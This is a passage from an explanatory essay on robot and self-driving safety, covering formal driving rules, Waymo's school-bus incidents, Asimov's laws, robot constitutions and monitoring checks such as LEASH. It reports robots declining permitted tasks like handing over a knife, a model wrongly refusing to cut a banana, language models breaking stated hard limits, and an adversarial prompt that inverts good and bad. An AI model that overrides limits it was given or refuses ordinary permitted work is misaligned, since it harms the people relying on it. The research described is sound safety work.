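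For a car following another, the rule is a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B.

The car behind is travelling at speed v and the one in front at u. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as B while the rear car speeds up at rate a for its whole reaction time ρ, then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is

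10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres.

If the gap is safe now, and the rear car responds as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car can never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. Allowing for unlimited braking would make the last term zero and raise the gap to about 54 metres, as though the car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose such limits, because the limits determine how much safety is given up to keep roads usable. The formula for a robot arm depends on a similar choice, the assumption that people walk.

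The rules for pedestrians require more interpretation. On a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority over cars. On a road with a pavement where cars have priority, a car may assume that people won't suddenly run out, though it must brake if someone enters the road far enough ahead. To apply these rules, the car needs to recognise the pedestrian, the type of road and often the colour of a traffic light.

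The guarantee covers the car's driving decisions but not its recognition of objects. Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that if nothing in the car breaks and everyone behaves within the assumed limits, only a sensing failure could cause an accident. In Tempe, RSS would have required a car to brake for a pedestrian who had entered the road at a safe distance. But given Uber's description of a stationary object in the next lane, RSS probably would not have required the car to respond.

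Mobileye's answer was to use several independent sensing systems. Suppose three systems each miss a danger with probability p, and the car follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is at most 3p². With p = 1 in 100,000, that is 3 in 10 billion. This also makes testing feasible, because engineers can check each system over roughly a hundred thousand hours of driving instead of the whole car over a billion hours.

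Separate sensors help with many errors when they fail independently, as when fog blinds a camera but may not affect radar. They help much less if the systems share an assumption about the world. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the software assigned the same goals whichever sensor had supplied the label. The goal of crossing the road was missing, and even perfect sensors would not have supplied it.

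### Hazards without a fault

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Traditional safety engineering focuses mostly on failures, so it is poorly suited to such a case. The car industry's standard for failures, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It includes designs that are inadequate for the situations they meet and misuse that designers could have foreseen.

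The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and test widely to find unknown ones. For Uber, people crossing the road away from a crosswalk were a known hazard. Costumes or vehicles that a car's developers never imagined are unknown hazards, which are harder to address because nobody can list them in advance.

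ISO 21448 gives developers a process to follow, but not a proof like the one for following distance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) argued that the industry still needed an equally convincing way to show that perception is safe enough, and that researchers had not studied closely enough how perception errors lead to collisions. Many errors don't affect safety, such as missing a bench 50 metres from the road, but placing a pedestrian in the wrong lane may be dangerous. A general accuracy score is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

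### Waymo and the school buses

American law requires drivers to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends a stop arm, because a child getting off may run into the road and nobody can reliably tell which child will. The rule replaces a judgment about a child's intentions with a signal that anyone can see, much as a light curtain does in a factory. Waymo's cars still broke this rule repeatedly.

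The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports that by late January Austin's school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's had documented nine. At least four of the Austin violations came after the software update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

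Recognising the signal is harder than it sounds. A flashing light is dark in some frames of video, so the software has to combine several frames. A stop arm seen edge-on is only a thin strip. Waymo met Austin's school district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests recognition was part of the problem. But a car could also recognise the signal and then plan its route badly, and regulators have not yet published a full explanation.

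In one case, a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. As at Kenwood High School, a human check failed, but here the car had already stopped and would have been safer without the answer.

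On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the software fix. This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the fix made no difference, because the months after the update may have included more reports and more driving. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

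The company also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, but they also make up nearly all the traffic. The totals can't show which group is safer without figures for how often each encounters a school bus.

Waymo's overall crash record is much stronger. In a comparison published in 2025, its researchers examined 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison is the company's own and depends on estimates of how often human drivers crash, but the differences are large. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be bad at following a particular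 rule. None of the school-bus incidents in Austin involved a collision, so a crash rate would not include them.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a stopped vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time, which would make the comparison less impressive. From 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. A self-driving car could follow a 15 mph limit near schools at those hours using only a map, a clock and a speedometer.

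## Safety rules written in words: from Asimov's laws to robot constitutions

A self-driving car can obey a speed limit because it can measure its own speed, but the best-known safety rules for robots, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, include nothing that a machine can measure. Asimov introduced them in "Runaround", a science-fiction story published in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

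Even the First Law alone requires a robot to recognise four things:

| What the robot must recognise | A hard case |
|---|---|
| A human being | Someone asleep under a blanket, or a shop-window dummy |
| An injury | A surgeon's cut, which wounds a patient in order to help |
| A cause | The robot hands a man a ladder, and he falls off it |
| The result of doing nothing | A child leans over a pond and may or may not fall in |

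In the story, a robot nicknamed Speedy has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous place on Mercury. The Second and Third Laws balance, so Speedy runs in circles until a man deliberately walks into danger and the First Law takes over. The plot depends on a conflict between the laws, and Speedy has no trouble recognising danger or a man who is in it.

A real robot would get into difficulty earlier. Suppose an engineer writes the first half of the law as

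forbidden(action) if human(x) and injures(action, x)

and gives the robot a reasoning program that never makes a mistake. A worker is crouching behind a crate with only a sleeve showing, and the vision program labels the sleeve "cloth". The reasoning program receives no statement that a human is there, so it correctly concludes that the rule lets the robot push the crate. Logic leads from true statements to true conclusions, but it can't repair a statement that is false or missing. A better reasoner would reach the same conclusion faster.

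In 2009 roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" (quoted in Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). Researchers had described parts of this difficulty long before.

### Exceptions without end

In the late 1970s John McCarthy described what he called the qualification problem. A plan to cross a river in a rowing boat works only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, the hull has no hole, and so on through a list that nobody can finish. The First Law has the same problem. A rule against cutting people needs an exception for surgery, which needs an exception for surgery without consent, which needs another for an unconscious patient who will otherwise die.

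McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing is wrong unless the available facts imply otherwise. The program can then plan the crossing without first ruling out every possible defect. But it still has to detect a hole if the boat has one. This moves much of the difficulty from writing the rule to recognising exceptions.

### How a word connects to a thing

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he applied the problem only to programs built from symbols, and hoped to solve it by combining symbols with neural networks.

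A program might store the facts that a pistol is a weapon, weapons cause injuries and injuries are harm. It could then answer questions about pistols without being able to find one on a table. Text alone doesn't help, according to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), because written words are symbols, like the stored facts.

Some roboticists think Harnad's problem is solved or badly posed. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) discusses Luc Steels's paper "The symbol grounding problem has been solved", and objects to Harnad's starting assumption that the mind is a system of symbols. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

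An object detector links the word "pistol" directly to images of pistols. "Harm" is much harder to link, because a cut, a poisoning and a fall look nothing alike, and a surgeon's cut may not count as harm. For safety, applying the word to the right cases matters more than understanding it, and researchers can test whether a robot applies it correctly.

### When errors are linked

Besides the four judgments in the table, a First Law robot has to judge whether its plan would actually prevent the harm. If it gets each of these five judgments right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

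0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

If a rule depends on five judgments that are each right 99 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, about one decision in twenty will contain a mistake. If the errors all have one cause, such as glare that spoils one scene in a hundred, the five judgments fail together in that scene and are all right in the other 99. A rule that needs every judgment to be right therefore fails less often when the errors are linked than when they are independent.

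For a backup, they are much worse. If a robot and a separate safety check each miss one danger in 100, and their errors are independent, both miss the same danger once in 10,000 cases. If they always fail on the same scenes, both miss it once in 100, and the check adds nothing. In between, suppose a share *s* of each one's misses comes from a common cause. With a miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss is roughly

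sp + ((1 − s)p)².

With p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, this comes to about 0.0011, or one in 900. At this miss rate, if a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if all misses were independent.

The robot also needs a default for when it is unsure. Let *F* be the harm done by acting when it shouldn't, and *M* the harm done by failing to act when it should. If the danger is real with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has one of pM. Acting is therefore better when

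p > F ÷ (F + M).

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case, taken from hospital reports, in which a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The robot could alert her. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed poisoning does 999, the robot should alert her when the probability of poisoning is above 0.1 per cent. For a robot deciding whether to shoot a man, with human guards ready to deal with him if it doesn't, wrongly shooting might do 999 units of harm and wrongly holding fire only 1. The robot should then shoot only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that he is a threat.

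If nobody else can stop a gunman, someone may die because a robot holds fire, so the harm from wrongly holding fire gets closer to the harm from wrongly shooting. A designer therefore can't simply tell every robot to do nothing when in doubt. The First Law doesn't help, because it forbids both injuring a person and letting one come to harm through inaction.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's proposal for armed robots, which an earlier section mentioned as part of his case for replacing soldiers, is a good example of careful reasoning that depends on perception. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a program that sits between the robot's controller and its weapons:

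1. The perception system gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty score. Commanders set the threshold for each class before the mission.
2. The governor turns the data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares them with coded constraints. One of these forbids an attack if the robot has properly identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.
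4. If the attack breaks no prohibition and the orders require it, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to anything else.
5. Otherwise it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.

Constraints from the law of war stay in the program permanently, and changing them takes special permission from two people. Constraints from a mission's orders are temporary. This makes the rules easy to inspect, and an investigator can find out which one blocked an attack.

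The governor treats the facts that are hardest to establish as inputs. If it receives a statement that a target has surrendered or is wounded, it changes the target's status and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. People also have to establish that the attack is authorised and militarily necessary. Arkin and colleagues, who built their prototype in a simulator, call it a "major assumption" that robots will be able to tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war.

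The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Watt's device works because the balls respond directly to the speed they limit. The ethical governor has only statements about surrender and military necessity to work from, because it cannot sense either directly.

### Constitutions for robots

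Language models changed the situation because they can take rules in plain English. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used them to direct Google DeepMind's robots in four office buildings for seven months, with more than 20 robots working at once. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at simple tasks in order to collect training data. At each stop, the system went through the same steps:

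1. A vision-language model described the camera picture in words and listed five objects.
2. A language model read the description together with a "robot constitution" and proposed tasks.
3. A language model then checked each task against the constitution. It either rejected the task or chose how to carry it out, for example with the robot's own program or with a person steering by remote control.

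The constitution began with rules adapted from Asimov. Other rules discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and stated that the robot had only one arm. But the language model applied these rules to a description of the scene and never received the picture. If the description left out a knife, the model could not apply the rule about sharp objects to it. Ahn and colleagues warned that such models do not guarantee safety. They added conventional controls, and each supervisor watched three to five of the mobile robots.

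A year later Sermanet and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested how well constitutions work. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, has three main kinds of test case. For the first, they took ordinary pictures from cameras mounted on robots or worn by people, had a model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and had an image generator add it. The model then wrote a situation and several instructions for the picture. The other two kinds used only text and came from hospital injury reports and from ethical dilemmas, including some from science fiction. The scored tests contained no video.

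People labelled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable. The score is the percentage of these labels that the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched. A separate "adversary" test used a prompt instructing the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution if it had one.

| Rules the model received | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
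| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 machine-written rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

DeepMind's headline figure was 84.3 per cent, but most of its lead over the model without rules comes from the adversary test. In normal use the lead is about four points. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without rules was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others were asked the less ambiguous question of whether it broke their constitution. Chance alone could also move a score based on 1,140 labels by about two points, and since the group compared 339 constitutions, the best score was probably partly luck. A written constitution seems to help a model a little in normal use and much more when the model has been corrupted.

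The amendments were an automated attempt to address the qualification problem. A language model invented a case in which a rule failed, wrote an exception to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, after inventing a robot surgeon that refused to operate because surgery injures people, it amended the First Law to include a clause about minimising harm. Ten rounds of this raised one set of 32 machine-written rules from 79.1 to 85.7 per cent in normal use, but lowered Asimov's laws from 85.1 to 81.5. Adding exceptions therefore does not always improve a rule. The 128 amended rules run to almost 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to check.

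Sermanet and colleagues also tried the system live on a video call. When asked about using "the tool on the left" on whatever was on the chopping board, it correctly worked out that this meant using a knife on someone's hand, and objected. In another scene it recognised a banana but objected to cutting it, misapplying a rule in its constitution that protected fragile items.

### From text to video to real robots

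These scores are a poor measure of vision, because an instruction to swing a chainsaw around is usually a bad one whatever the picture contains. Sermanet's group recognised this and added 59 images for which the answer depends on what is in view. Jindal and colleagues tested vision more directly in ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 still images. An AI program generated the videos and images, and people supplied the correct answers.

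Given a written description, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate on video than on text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less. In 56 per cent of the videos, Gemini identified, to within half a second, the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The researchers had dropped videos on which the human judges disagreed too much, so ambiguous real-life scenes would probably be harder.

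The still images tested whether a model could apply a physical limit of the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", to the objects in front of it. The models broke such rules in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. After training on just 200 similar examples with the reasoning written out, one of DeepMind's robot models broke them less often than any of the others.

By November 2026 researchers were running such tests on real arms. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let leading models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. When told to put "the item on the left" into the water on the right, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

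Their remedy, also called LEASH, adds a written safety policy and a second model that checks the robot's work against it. This model looks at the current camera images and gives a safety score to the task, to each action, and again to each pouring movement or opening of the gripper. If the score is too low, the robot may not proceed. On the physical arm, with each task run once, the models caused harm in this many tasks:

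| Model in control | Without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

"Harm" here includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Thirteen runs are very few. A robot that caused harm in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing all 13 safely. The simulated results are firmer. Over 276 runs, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2 per cent to zero, and the checks added less than 2 per cent to the time.

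### One camera for the action and the check

Supporters of this approach can point out that a model which reads the scene supplies the judgment that Arkin's governor lacked, so nobody had to write a rule about phones and water. The objection is that the check now relies on the same perception as the action. If a bowl of clear water looks empty in the camera image, the controlling model will put the phone in and the checking model may well approve.

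How serious this is depends on why robots make mistakes. LEASH used the same cameras with and without the checks, so better images can't explain the improvement. Many of the original accidents probably happened because the controlling model did not account for a danger that was in view. In simulation, the checking model blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the better controlling models refused the rest once they had the written policy. A check that shares the robot's cameras can therefore be very useful against plans that overlook visible dangers.

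A constitution is much weaker against misleading information. At Kenwood High School, the first human reviewer saw the same image as the software and also mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told by text message to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution can prevent that delivery if the robot has no trustworthy information about the package. They proposed a separate, guarded "safety brain" to check every command, but did not build it, and noted that it too would need trustworthy camera images.

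One test used a second model to check a self-driving car's commands after an attacker had corrupted them. It covered only seven situations, such as a collision with a pedestrian. The checker judged five correctly without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with the best prompts and constitutions. The attacker had changed the commands but not the pictures, so the test gives no evidence about bad images.

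### Four ways to back up the check

**Independent sensors** can break the link. A heat camera might detect the worker behind the crate, and a force sensor in the gripper can tell a full cup from an empty one. The earlier calculation implies that a small overlap between sensors accounts for most of the remaining risk, so engineers should look carefully for anything the sensors still have in common. That includes assumptions in the software that interprets their data, as in Uber's test car. Extra sensors do little to help a robot recognise intent, because a heat camera can't detect whether a man means to surrender.

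**Asking a person** works only if the robot can tell when to ask. *HiL Bench* tested models on programming and database tasks that lacked some necessary information. Models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training improved one model's judgment, so this weakness may not last. DeepMind now tests whether robots ask for human help when unsure, using ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The benchmark also covers refusing unsafe commands and predicting whether a task is possible. *ARC* (2026) objects that passing it would not certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site. The person who answers also needs a better view than the robot has, or at least more time.

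**Abstaining** is safe only when doing nothing is safe, and it can make a robot useless. On the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife. With LEASH, those were the only two of the 13 tasks that each of them failed. In some trials the models lifted the arm and then gave up, and in many they never started, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Abstaining also works only if the robot is unsure when it should be, and a robot that has mistaken the worker's sleeve for a cloth may have no doubts.

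**Measurable limits** can be enforced by a separate program, so they don't have to depend on the model's judgment. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) separate hard limits, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre, from rules that depend on meaning, such as not handing over a tool blade first. They gave four models the hard limits in writing and the sensor readings as numbers, so the models didn't have to recognise anything. Over sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in one session. These were small models, and stronger ones were already available. Still, the result shows that a language model can break a rule even when it has all the facts, unlike the flawless logical engine in the earlier example. An ordinary program can reliably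 compare a distance with 0.5, so Bajrami and colleagues would have one enforce the hard limits. Their rules also make the robot stop if its camera disconnects.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several designs that put a filter between the model and the motors. One, CORE, marks unsafe regions in the camera image and uses them to filter the robot's movements, so its reliability depends on how accurately it marks those regions. A separation distance measured by a safety-rated sensor does not depend on this marking.

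DeepMind follows a similar layered plan. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the model can halt a humanoid when someone comes near and restart it once the area is clear. But the model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same ability in an earlier version as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

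Limits on speed and force protect people even when a robot has misjudged almost everything, provided its job is harmless when done slowly and gently. They don't stop a robot from gently putting a phone in water. They offer little protection from an armed robot, because a bullet does the same damage however slowly the robot pulls the trigger.
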